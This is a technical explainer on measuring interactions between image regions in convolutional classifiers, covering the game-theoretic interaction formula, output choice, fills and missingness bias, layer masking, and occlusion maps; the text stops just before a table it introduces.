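# Non-additive interactions between image regions in convolutional image classifiers

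## What it means for two image regions to interact

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "bicycle" or "goldfish". To find out which parts of the image produced a score, researchers hide parts of it and record how the score changes. Two regions interact, for a given network and class, when how much hiding one region affects the score depends on whether the other is visible. For example, hiding one wheel of a bicycle may barely change the "bicycle" score while the other wheel is visible, but lower it sharply when the other wheel is already hidden.

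### From pixels to class confidence

The input to the network is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters over this grid, each a block of weights that often covers 3 × 3 positions. At every location, the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then passes the result through a nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is one filter at one location, and its activation is the output of this function.

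The next layer applies its own filters to these activations, so each of its units depends on a larger patch of the picture. The patch a unit depends on is its receptive field. With 3 × 3 filters moved one step at a time, receptive fields are 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second and 7 × 7 in the third. Pooling layers make them grow faster by replacing each small block of activations, say 2 × 2, with its maximum or average, so that one step on the new grid spans two steps on the old one. Near the top of a deep network, a receptive field can cover the whole picture.

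Many networks finish by averaging the last grid over all positions and applying one more set of weights, which gives one number per class, called the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability for one class, called the class confidence, depends on every logit, so it can fall because another class's logit has risen.

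### The definition

The image is divided into regions, such as the cells of a grid, and S is any set of these regions. The value v(S) is the network's output for the chosen class when only the regions in S are visible and a fill, such as plain grey, covers the rest. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (Li and Zhang, 2023) defines v(S) this way, with a fixed baseline value replacing each hidden input. The output may be a logit or a class confidence, and the choice can change the size and even the sign of an interaction, so anyone reporting an interaction needs to say which output they used.

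The output is additive if each region changes it by the same amount whatever else is visible. Then v(S) is v(none), the output with everything hidden, plus one fixed contribution for each region in S. For two regions A and B, the interaction is the part of their joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained:

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The last term, v(none), is needed because a network returns some score even for a grey rectangle. Both v(A) and v(B) include that starting score, so subtracting them removes it twice, although v(AB) includes it only once. Suppose v(none) is 0.05, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.20, with no dependence between them. Then v(A) = 0.35, v(B) = 0.25 and v(AB) = 0.55. The calculation correctly gives zero interaction with the last term, but would give −0.05 without it.

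The formula can also be written as [v(AB) − v(A)] − [v(B) − v(none)]. The first bracket is what B adds when A is visible, and the second is what B adds when A is hidden. Swapping A and B leaves the total unchanged, so A changes the effect of B by exactly as much as B changes the effect of A.

The formula comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can achieve together. Here, the image regions are the players. In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal credit Owen with probably the first attempt at such a measure, which Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered twenty years later. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived measures of this kind from the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms. Game theorists define v(none)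 as zero, so they can simply compare v(AB) with v(A) + v(B). That comparison is unsafe for a classifier because its v(none) may not be zero.

The sign convention has been stable. An interaction is positive when the regions add more together than separately, which makes them complementary, and negative when they add less, in which case they are usually called redundant. Fujimoto and colleagues use the terms this way, as does *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), which is about estimating these quantities quickly. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) applies the same four-term formula to images, using pairs of patches placed in an otherwise empty picture, but it studies detectors, which locate objects as well as name them.

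### Either suffices, or both needed

Suppose an image has only two regions, A and B, and let v be the class confidence. The invented numbers below illustrate the two extremes.

| | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Loss from hiding one | Loss from hiding both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| Both needed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.85 |

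The first row could describe a picture of two goldfish, where one fish is enough for the class. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.05 = −0.85. Someone who hides one fish at a time finds no drop in the score and might conclude that neither fish matters. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, used the logical expression "1 OR 1" to expose this mistake. If only one value is masked, the result is still certain to be 1, so masking one value at a time makes both seem irrelevant. In their calculation an unknown value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so with both masked the chance of a 1 is 3/4. Knowing either value or both raises that chance by 1/4, so the interaction is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4.

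*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests heatmap methods on inputs with two patches, either of which alone gives the exact prediction. A good method should mark both. Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest area that preserves the output, mostly marked only one. Most of the other methods marked both, but some of them may mark everything.

In the second row, the network needs both regions, such as two halves of an object. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = +0.85. Hiding either half lowers the output by the full 0.85, and hiding the other half as well lowers it no further. Here single occlusions do show that both regions matter, but the two drops add up to 1.70, twice the drop from hiding both halves together.

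Li and Zhang call the "both needed" pattern an AND interaction and the "either suffices" pattern an OR interaction. For a picture of two regions, their AND formula is the four-term difference above and their OR formula is its negative, so the goldfish case has an OR interaction of +0.85. The AND and OR descriptions each reproduce all four values of v. A real network's output may mix the two patterns, and according to *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024), there is still no standard way to divide an output between them.

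### Why the sign flips when regions are hidden

Redundant regions have a negative interaction because, starting with both hidden, revealing them together raises the classifier's score by less than the sum of their separate gains. Equivalently, starting with both visible, hiding them together lowers the score by more than the sum of their separate losses.

Write the loss from hiding a set of regions as the full output minus the output without them. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function with Applications to Game Theory*, call this quantity the dual of v. For a picture of two regions, hiding both loses v(AB) − v(none), hiding A loses v(AB) − v(B), and hiding B loses v(AB) − v(A). Subtract the two separate losses from the joint loss:

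excess loss = v(A) + v(B) − v(AB) − v(none)

The excess loss, which is the loss from hiding both regions minus the losses from hiding each one alone, equals the interaction with its sign reversed. In the goldfish case, the excess loss is 0.85 − 0 − 0 = +0.85 and the interaction is −0.85. In the "both needed" case, the excess loss is 0.85 − 0.85 − 0.85 = −0.85 and the interaction is +0.85. Compared with the sum of their separate effects, redundant regions add less to the score when shown together and reduce it more when hidden together, while complementary regions do the opposite. The meaning of "positive" in a paper therefore depends on whether the formula measures what showing the regions adds or what hiding them takes away.

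With more than two regions, the reversal is exact only if both measurements use the same context, meaning the same other regions are visible. For a context S, the interaction is v(S with A and B) − v(S with A) − v(S with B) + v(S). Showing A and B on a blank picture measures it in an empty context, while hiding them in the full picture measures it, with the sign reversed, in the context of all the other regions. The interaction can differ between these contexts. For example, a classifier might give a confidence of 0.90 when at least two of three regions A, B and C are visible, and 0.05 otherwise. On a blank picture, the interaction between A and B is 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.05 = +0.85, so they are complementary. With C visible, it is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.05 = −0.85, so they are redundant. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) give this kind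 of dependence as their reason for measuring a pair in many contexts.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) uses "redundant" in a different, statistical sense, for correlated inputs that share information. Two eyes usually appear together in photographs of faces, so they are correlated across a dataset, but a particular network may still need both of them. Whether it does can be determined only from the values of v.

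### Where interactions arise inside the network

A purely linear network could have no interactions between regions in its logits. A convolution without its nonlinear function is a weighted sum plus a bias, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, treat it as exactly that: the change in the output is the sum of the changes in the inputs, each times its weight. Average pooling is a weighted sum too. Stack any number of such layers and the result is still one weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. Each region then supplies its own term, with one value when the region is visible and another when the fill covers it. In the four-term formula every term appears twice with a plus and twice with a minus, in matching pairs, and everything cancels. (The fill for A must not depend on whether B is visible, and softmax would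 still make the class confidences interact.)

Real networks are approximately additive only for small changes to a given image. A first-order Taylor expansion, as *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) describes it, replaces the class score near that image with a linear function of the pixels. This approximation is additive, so it cannot represent interactions between regions. Greying out a whole region is also a much larger change than those for which the approximation holds well.

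A filter that lies across the border between regions A and B combines their pixels in one sum. An edge with one side in each region is a typical case. The sum alone creates no interaction, but the threshold applied after it can. Shrikumar and colleagues show a single rectified unit with a bias of −10, whose output stays at zero until its input passes 10. If A and B each supply 6 to that unit when visible and nothing when hidden, either region alone leaves the output at zero, but both together supply 12 and raise it to 2, an interaction of +2. If each supplied 12, the output would be 2 for either alone and 14 for both, an interaction of +10, because the bias is subtracted once in the joint case and twice across the separate ones. A unit that stays above its threshold whether both regions, either one or neither is visible contributes no interaction.

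A rectified unit can also produce the "either suffices" pattern if it feeds the output through a negative weight. In another small network from the same paper, the output rises with the sum of two inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays flat. The output is 0 with neither input and 1 with one or both, so the interaction is −1. When both inputs are 1, setting either to zero changes nothing. The gradient, meaning the rate at which the output changes with each input, is also zero at that point, so gradient-based methods miss the inputs just as single occlusions do. The paper also uses a rectified unit to compute the minimum of two inputs, which is the "both needed" case when the inputs are 0 or 1.

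Max pooling produces redundancy more directly. If one unit in the pooled block responds to A with an activation of 1 and its neighbour responds equally to B, the maximum is 1 whether one or both regions are visible, so the second region adds nothing to the pooled output.

Suppression can also cause negative interactions, and it is easy to mistake for redundancy. Suppose A supplies +1 to a rectified unit without bias and B supplies −1. The unit outputs 1 with A alone and 0 in the other three conditions, so the interaction is −1, even though B cancels A and cannot substitute for it. Because the interaction alone does not distinguish suppression from redundancy, a careful measurement includes all four values of v.

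Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, built a detection method on the principle that nonlinear activation functions create interactions. The method uses the weights to find which inputs are combined. In a convolutional network, how early two regions can interact depends on the distance between them. If A and B lie far apart, the lower layers process them separately, and they cannot interact until a nonlinear unit has a receptive field that reaches both. According to *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019), a main obstacle to understanding these networks is that the effect of any image part on a hidden activation depends on the state of many other parts, and the role of each hidden unit depends on the activity of others. Their own design keeps receptive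 fields small and averages the local logits, which makes well-separated regions additive. A large receptive field makes an interaction possible, but the unit must also cross a threshold, or switch from one maximum to another, as the regions are added or removed.

*Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016), which compares the classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16 with neurons in the visual system, provides some direct evidence from inside trained networks. The experiment placed one object above the centre of a grey background and another below it, and compared each unit's response to the pair with its responses to the objects alone. In every layer examined, the typical response to the pair fell between the average and the sum of the separate responses. A response below the sum suggests negative interaction, but the sum counts the response to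 the empty background twice, so some of the shortfall may come from not subtracting v(none) from the sum. The experiment also measured single units, and later layers can strengthen, cancel or reverse an interaction before it reaches the logit.

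## Choosing the regions, the fill and the output to measure

Computing v(S) requires choosing which network output to measure, how to divide the image into regions, and what to fill the hidden regions with. Each choice can create an interaction that does not come from how the network combines evidence, or hide one that does.

### Logit, probability or log-odds

Suppose a two-class classifier has an exactly additive "bicycle" logit, so regions A and B each raise it by 3 whatever else is visible. If the other class's logit stays at 0, the confidence for "bicycle" is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The table shows this network's outputs for two starting logits.

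| Starting logit | Confidence, both hidden | Confidence, either one visible | Confidence, both visible | Interaction in probability | Interaction in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.982 | −0.36 | 0 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.500 | +0.41 | 0 |

The same two regions look redundant in the first row and complementary in the second when the output is a probability, because the curve that converts logits to probabilities is S-shaped. From a starting logit of −2, region A alone raises the probability to 0.731, so B can add little before it reaches 1. From −6, A moves the probability along the flat bottom of the curve, and B then moves it up the steep part. A different fill or a larger context can shift the starting logit and so reverse the sign of an interaction in probability, even though each region still adds 3 to the logit.

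The curve that converts logits to confidences can also hide an interaction. Suppose the logit is −6 when both regions are hidden, −3 when only A or only B is visible, and −2.28 when both are visible. Revealing B adds 3 when A is hidden but only 0.72 when A is visible, an interaction of −2.28. The corresponding confidences are about 0.002, 0.047, 0.047 and 0.093, and their interaction is almost zero.

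Probability is the right output for questions about confidence, such as whether a set of regions keeps it above 0.9. The logit is better for questions about how the network combines evidence, but adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If A and B together raise every logit by 2, and neither changes any logit alone, the class's logit has an interaction of +2 that doesn't affect the probabilities or the decision.

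The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a class confidence p, are unaffected by such common shifts. They equal the class's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other logits. With two classes, this is the difference between the two logits, so additive logits give additive log-odds. With three or more classes, additive logits can give non-additive log-odds. For example, suppose three classes all start at logit 0, region A raises the first rival's logit by 3, and region B raises the second rival's by 3. Every logit is additive, but the log-odds of the remaining class fall from −0.693 to −3.049 with either region alone and to −3.693 with both, an interaction of +1.71.

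Log-odds are therefore suited to measuring how strongly the network favours one class over all the others combined. For comparing a class with a single rival, such as "bicycle" with "tricycle", the difference between their logits is safer, because it cancels shifts common to both logits and is additive whenever they are. Both quantities are best calculated from the logits, because a confidence rounded to 1.000 no longer shows how far ahead the class was.

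### Grid cells, colour segments or pixels

An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, which form about 1.26 billion pairs. Dividing the image into cells of 16 × 16 pixels reduces this to 196 regions and 19,110 pairs. Cells of 28 × 28 give 64 regions and 2,016 pairs, and cells of 56 × 56 give 16 regions and 120 pairs. Testing every possible set of regions is practical only on the coarsest of these grids, where it takes 2^16, or 65,536, runs of the network.

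A grid is easy to draw and gives regions of equal area, but its lines run through objects. Segmentation programs such as SLIC, which groups pixels by colour and position, follow outlines more closely. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, point out that SLIC, like a grid, can still break up one object or merge unrelated areas. Their method starts from detected edges and builds a hierarchy of segments, partly according to how the network responds. This may give more meaningful regions, but it may also divide the same photograph differently for two networks, which makes their interactions harder to compare.

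The placement of region borders determines what counts as an interaction. If a grid line cuts a bicycle wheel in half and the network responds only to a whole wheel, the two halves are measured as complementary. If a larger cell contains the whole wheel, this interaction does not appear, because any dependence inside a region is counted as part of that region's separate effect. Similarly, if one cell covers both goldfish in a picture, the redundancy between them does not appear.

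Using single pixels as regions avoids this problem but creates worse ones. Zhou and colleagues argue from the structure of convolution that a filter's output may hardly change when one pixel is hidden, because the neighbouring pixels still support it. Every pixel in a patch can then seem unimportant even though the patch as a whole matters. Images with scattered hidden pixels are also unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) examined this effect by hiding about 9,000 pixels, or 18% of the image, from the classifier VGG-16. Part of the fall in the score came from the isolation of the pixels and part from the information they carried. This separation is only approximate, because changing how isolated the hidden pixels are also changes which parts of the picture they cover. A search over single pixels can even produce a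 scatter of dots that is meaningless to a person but that the network still classifies confidently.

For most purposes a grid is the better starting point, with segments as a second test when the question concerns particular object parts.

### Missingness bias and the ordinary fills

A convolution operates on a complete grid of numbers, so a researcher who removes part of an image has to fill the gap with something. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) coined the term "missingness bias" for errors caused by the fill rather than by the loss of the original content. They blacked out increasing numbers of 16 × 16 patches in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, and passed each picture to ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

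The predictions drifted towards a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". By the time a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to its content. The prediction changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first, so the loss of evidence is an unlikely explanation. The results were similar for ResNet-18, InceptionV3 and VGG-16, and for ResNet-50 with SLIC segments and with square patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide, although the largest patches reduced the effect.

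There is no special reason to treat black as neutral. The mean colour of the whole dataset is closer to what a network usually receives, but when Jain and colleagues tried it, along with random colours, the results closely resembled those for black. Another option is to fill each segment with its own mean colour. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) notes that this may fail to hide a segment of nearly uniform colour. A grey car door filled with its own average grey looks almost the same, so the measured effect of hiding it, and every interaction that involves it, will be close to zero.

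Blurring a region keeps its general colours and avoids hard edges. In the ResNet-50 experiments it reduced missingness bias without removing it, but it also left evidence behind, since people could still roughly tell the class of a completely blurred photograph. *IBO* (2024), which deals with images of tissue, also objects that blur obscures features but does not delete them. If the network still recognises a blurred goldfish, blurring both fish barely lowers the score, and the test does not reveal the redundancy between them.

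An inpainting network fills hidden regions with content generated from the visible parts, aiming for a picture that could have been a real photograph. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compared two such networks, DeepFill and the newer LaMa, with segment mean colour. The distance between the statistics of filled and real images, measured using InceptionV3, was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for mean colour and 56.5 for DeepFill, so generated content is not automatically more realistic than a flat colour. In one photograph of a band-aid, the explanation ranked the band-aid as the most important segment with LaMa but with none of eight simple colour fills, though this is a single example. Explanations with LaMa took about 12 seconds each, compared with 4 for mean colour.

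Inpainting can distort measured interactions. Lindl and colleagues note that the content it generates depends on which segments are hidden together, and that an object in two segments may disappear only when both are hidden. Suppose a classifier needs both halves of an object to give a high score. If only one half is hidden, the inpainting network rebuilds it from the other, and the score stays high. The score drops only when both halves are hidden. The four outputs then match the "either suffices" pattern, although the classifier needs both halves.

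Traces left outside the mask can be enough for such a reconstruction. In a photograph of three rose hips, LaMa restored the fruit from a thin rim that the mask had missed, and removed it once the mask extended further. But extending the masks makes neighbouring regions begin to overlap. The shared strip is visible only when both regions are, so anything it contributes to the score looks like a complementary interaction.

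### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to keep hidden content out of the calculation instead of finding a better colour for it. Their method, layer masking, sends a mask through the network alongside the image, with 1 for visible positions and 0 for hidden ones. It works as follows:

1. Before each convolution or pooling layer, set the hidden positions to zero. Then fill those next to the border with the average of their visible neighbours, and repeat this outwards until the filled strip is at least as wide as the layer's filter. The filter then meets no sudden edge.
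2. Apply the layer as usual.
3. Pass the mask through max pooling with the same filter size and step. An output position counts as visible if any of the inputs under the filter was visible.
4. At layers that treat every position separately, such as ReLU, set the hidden positions to zero and leave the mask as it is.
5. Where the network adds two branches together, keep only the positions that are visible in both.
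6. At the final averaging step, average over the visible positions only, and calculate the logits from the result.

With this method, ResNet-50 kept a top-1 accuracy of over 70% on ImageNet when up to half of the picture was removed in random 16 × 16 patches. (Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct.) The table gives its accuracy as regions were removed in random order, averaged from nothing removed to everything removed. Each method of division produced about 200 regions.

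| Fill | 16 × 16 cells | SLIC segments | Quickshift segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.347 | 0.395 |
| Grey (ImageNet mean) | 0.240 | 0.418 | 0.463 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.542 | 0.551 |

The shape of the regions matters a lot with black or grey fill and very little with layer masking, which suggests that much of the damage comes from the scattered squares themselves rather than from the content they hide. The results for removal order also suggest this. With black squares, average accuracy was lower when random patches were covered (0.181) than when the most relevant patches were covered first (0.340), although losing the most relevant patches should do more harm. With layer masking, accuracy was higher for random patches (0.577) than for the most relevant first (0.484), as expected.

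Whether layer masking beats grey depends on how the network was trained. Some training recipes cover parts of the images with grey, and a ResNet-50 trained that way averaged 0.723 with grey cells and 0.605 with layer masking. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that grey also did better on EfficientNet and MobileNet-v3, which were both trained this way. It therefore helps to check what kind of images the network was trained on before choosing a fill.

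High accuracy on masked pictures also does not guarantee correct interactions. The final step of layer masking divides by the number of visible positions, which can create an interaction by itself. Suppose a network averages the evidence from three equal regions, with 6 from A, 4 from B and 2 from C. If the fill for hidden regions contributes no evidence, the output is exactly additive. Under layer masking, the output is 2 with C alone, 4 with A and C, 3 with B and C, and 4 with all three, so the interaction between A and B is 4 − 4 − 3 + 2 = −1. With everything hidden, the step divides zero by zero, so v(none) is undefined. Layer masking is therefore most useful when much of the picture stays visible and the hidden regions are small, since the divisor then changes little.

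### How edges and unfamiliar inputs produce false interactions

Filling a cell with grey or black creates a border around it, and many filters in the early layers respond to edges. Balasubramanian and Feizi observed unusually high activations along the border of a hidden square when they set its content to zero, and attributed them to such filters. This can create an interaction between neighbouring cells. Suppose a network is additive except that its logit drops by 0.01 for each pixel of border between picture and fill. Hiding one 16 × 16 cell creates 64 pixels of border and lowers the logit by 0.64, as does hiding the cell next to it. Hiding both creates only 96 pixels of border, because the side between them is no longer a border, and lowers the logit by 0.96. Measured in the full picture, the interaction is 0 + 0.64 + 0.64 − 0.96 = +0.32. Two cells without a common side would give zero,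 so the shared side alone makes these neighbours look complementary.

Softening the edges is one remedy. RISE, which hides random parts of an image, fades the fill in towards the centre of each part, and *Smooth-edged Perturbations Improve Perturbation-based Image Explanations* (2024) extends the idea to other methods. However, pixels along a soft edge are only partly hidden, which makes the definition of v(S) less precise.

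Unfamiliar inputs tend to distort the output suddenly. Suppose two background cells contain no evidence for "dog". The confidence is 0.90 with both visible and 0.88 with either one hidden. Hiding both completes a crossword-like pattern, and the confidence falls to 0.30. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.30 = −0.56, which looks like strong redundancy between the two cells. Checking the full set of logits helps to expose the mistake. If the "dog" logit has hardly changed and the "crossword puzzle" logit has risen sharply, the effect comes from the fill. This check can miss some cases, because an unfamiliar pattern can also lower the "dog" logit.

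The outline of a hidden object can itself be evidence for the object's class. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects exactly along their contours, then cut each mask into four pieces and moved the pieces to opposite corners. Accuracy should be lower with the intact mask than with the rearranged one, because the intact mask covers the whole object. For classes such as sunglasses and obelisks, this gap was much smaller with black or grey fills than with layer masking, which suggests that the network recognised the object by its silhouette. Hiding both lenses of a pair of sunglasses can likewise leave a sunglasses-shaped black patch, which keeps the score too high and makes the interaction between the lenses more positive. The fill colour can also push the network towards the wrong class. Under a black mask, ResNet-50 often classified the prairie grouse as a black grouse.

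A newer approach is to correct the network's outputs for partly hidden images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a single linear layer on a network's logits so that partly hidden images would receive the same class as the complete ones. This reduced the changes in predicted class, often by more than retraining the whole network did. Their vision tests used medical images and a vision transformer, which processes an image as separate patches, so it is unclear how well the correction works for convolutional networks. When used to measure interactions, the correction may also remove real effects, because it is trained to reproduce the complete image's class even when the decisive region is hidden. And if each hiding rate has its own correction, as Sridhar and colleagues recommend, the four terms of an interaction pass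 through different formulas, whose constants no longer cancel.

These experiments all measured accuracy, predicted classes or rankings of regions. They show that fills distort v(S), but not how large the resulting false interactions are. Still, Jain and colleagues found serious instability when they ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. LIME hides random sets of regions and fits an additive model to the outputs. The regions it ranked highest agreed little better between colours than random choices would. Jain and colleagues fitted the additive model to logits, so softmax cannot have caused the disagreement.

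### A minimum routine

A single setting is therefore not enough, and a basic check should use two fills, each with two region sizes. For a 224 × 224 photograph, cells of 28 and 56 pixels are a reasonable pair. Measuring every pair of cells in the full picture takes 2,081 runs of the network on the finer grid and 137 on the coarser one, or 4,436 runs across both grids and both fills. The fills should have different weaknesses. Dataset mean colour makes hard edges but never depends on which other regions are hidden, while blur makes soft edges but leaves some evidence in the hidden region. Layer masking can replace blur if the researcher has access to the network's internal layers.

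Each run should store all the logits, since the probabilities can be computed from them without running the model again. Including a few pairs of background cells with the same spacing as the pairs of interest also helps, because they show how large an interaction the fill produces where none should exist.

Cell numbers don't match between grids, so results have to be compared by parts of the picture, as in "the two wheels are redundant". Such a claim survives if the logit interaction keeps its sign with both fills and both sizes and clearly exceeds that of the background pairs. If it holds only in probabilities, it is a claim about confidence in that context. If it holds with only one fill, the fill is the more likely explanation until another test shows otherwise.

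The write-up should report the findings that failed as well as those that held up, because the choice of fill can completely change a conclusion. In benchmarks that rank explanation methods by hiding pixels, for example, different fills had led to different winners. Bluecher et al. (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, obtained consistent rankings across 40 fills only after combining two tests, one that hides the most important pixels first and one that hides the least important first.

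## Occluding one region at a time, and what the resulting map misses

The simplest occlusion experiment is to cover one part of an image at a time and record how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, did this with an eight-layer network trained on ImageNet. They wanted to know whether the network recognised the object or relied on its surroundings.

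### Making an occlusion map

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on the complete picture and record the output for the chosen class.
2. Cover a square in one corner with a fill (Zeiler and Fergus used grey) and run the network again.
3. Record the new output at the square's position.
4. Uncover the square, move it by a fixed step, and repeat until it has visited the whole picture.
5. Subtract each recorded output from the output for the complete picture, and draw the differences as a heatmap.

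Moving a 32-pixel square across a 224 × 224 image 8 pixels at a time gives 625 positions, while a grid of 28-pixel cells gives only 64. Adding up the values makes sense only for the grid, because overlapping squares cover the same pixels many times.

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the class confidence itself, without the subtraction, so low values mark the important areas in their maps. They also plotted the most likely label at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the "Pomeranian" confidence, and the label changed to "tennis ball". Another map recorded the total activation of one filter in the fifth layer. In a photograph of a car, the most active filter responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A region can therefore cause strong activity inside the network without much affecting the output.

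The size of the occluding square can change the map completely. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. *SAM* (2020) tested pictures of a tennis ball on an empty background, with the ball either 19 or 84 pixels wide. When the square was much smaller than the ball, the map tended to be blank, probably because the network could still recognize the ball from the rest of it.

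This dependence on size is a sign of interaction. If the output were additive, hiding a 56-pixel cell would lower it by the sum of the drops from hiding each of the four 28-pixel cells inside it separately. A much larger drop means that the small cells are mostly redundant, and a much smaller one that they are mostly complementary. Comparing the two grids takes only 81 runs, including one on the complete picture. The comparison is rough, though, because the four small squares have twice as much border as the large one, and borders can also affect the output.

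### What each value measures

The value for region A is v(all regions) − v(all regions except A). This measures the effect of A when every other region is visible, so it doesn't show what effect A would have if some of them were hidden.

In an invented example, a classifier's "dog" logit is 0 when the whole picture is hidden. The logit rises by 4 if both halves of the dog's face are visible and by 3 if at least one front paw is visible, so it is 7 for the complete picture. The table compares the drop from hiding each region alone with the gain from showing it alone on a blank image.

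| Region | Drop when hidden alone | Gain when shown alone |
|---|---|---|
| Left half of face | 4 | 0 |
| Right half of face | 4 | 0 |
| Left paw | 0 | 3 |
| Right paw | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 8 | 6 |

The occlusion map assigns the whole effect of the face to each half of it. It also assigns zero to each paw, although hiding both paws together would lower the logit by 3. These errors almost cancel when the map's values are added, because the sum is 8 and the true total is 7. So a sum close to the true total does not show that the output is additive.

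Showing each region alone produces the opposite errors. Neither half of the face has any effect without the other, while each paw appears fully responsible for an effect that either can produce. These images are also mostly fill, so they are more prone to the distortions it causes.

Averaging the two columns gives 2 for each half of the face and 1.5 for each paw. These add up to exactly 7 because an interaction between two regions counts twice in the sum of the drops and not at all in the sum of the gains, so the average counts it once. The averages are only guaranteed to add up to the total when all the interactions are between pairs. They don't for the earlier classifier, which gives a confidence of 0.90 when at least two of three regions are visible and 0.05 otherwise. Hiding one region leaves the confidence at 0.90 and showing only one leaves it at 0.05, so both maps are blank, even though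 the three regions together raise the confidence by 0.85.

The map also gives every pixel in a square the same value. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) points out that this can credit a pixel with an interaction it has no part in. In the example, a patch of carpet in the same square as half of the dog's face would also get a value of 4.

### When hiding a region raises the score

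Some values in an occlusion map are negative, which means the output rose when the region was hidden. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, for example, hiding the dog may increase the confidence for "cat". *Grad-CAM* suggests that such regions may contain evidence for other, confusing classes.

A region can have a negative value in a confidence map even when it raises the class's logit. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only classes and both have a logit of 2, so the confidence for "cat" is 0.50. Hiding the dog's face lowers the "dog" logit to 0 and the "cat" logit to 1.5. The confidence for "cat" rises to 0.82 although its logit has fallen. The dog's face would therefore appear as weak support for "cat" in a logit map but as strong interference in a confidence map.

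The 2019 paper *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* tries to separate these two causes. Its method searches for a small, smooth mask that raises a chosen class's confidence when the pixels under it are blurred. When the search optimised only for confidence, it found different masks on each attempt. The paper suggests that softmax caused this, because a mask can increase confidence either by raising the class's own logit or by lowering the others. Two extra terms in the objective, one favouring each route, both made the masks more consistent. For a photograph classed as a mobile home, the term for the class's own logit picked out the windows, and the term for rival classes picked out parts of a truck.

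In tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, blurring the selected pixels closed about 49% of the gap between the original confidence and 1 for VGG-19, and about 45% for ResNet-18. The masks covered less than 4% of the pixels. The search chose these pixels because blurring them together raised the confidence, so the result does not show what blurring each one separately would do. Some masks may also have raised the confidence through oddities of the network instead of by removing misleading evidence.

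Whether a region lowers the output can also depend on which other regions are visible. In the earlier example of suppression, hiding B raises the output only if A is visible. An occlusion map would therefore mark B as harmful, but B would appear to do nothing if it were shown alone on a blank image.

### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers often test a heatmap by hiding or revealing pixels in the order of importance it gives them. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two such tests. The deletion test removes the most important pixels first and plots the class confidence against the fraction removed. A good ranking should make the confidence fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test starts with a hidden image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

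The insertion and deletion tests use different fills. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred picture, because the classifier may label an oval inserted on a plain background as a balloon. Deletion uses a constant colour, because a good classifier can often reconstruct small blurred areas from their surroundings. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion scores depend much more on the fill than insertion scores do.

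A single curve cannot distinguish a bad ranking from an interaction. The table below gives invented confidences for two networks, with regions ranked in the order A, B, C. The first network's output is additive, with A contributing nothing, B contributing 0.80 and C contributing 0.10. In the second, A and B together contribute 0.80 only when both are visible, and C again contributes 0.10.

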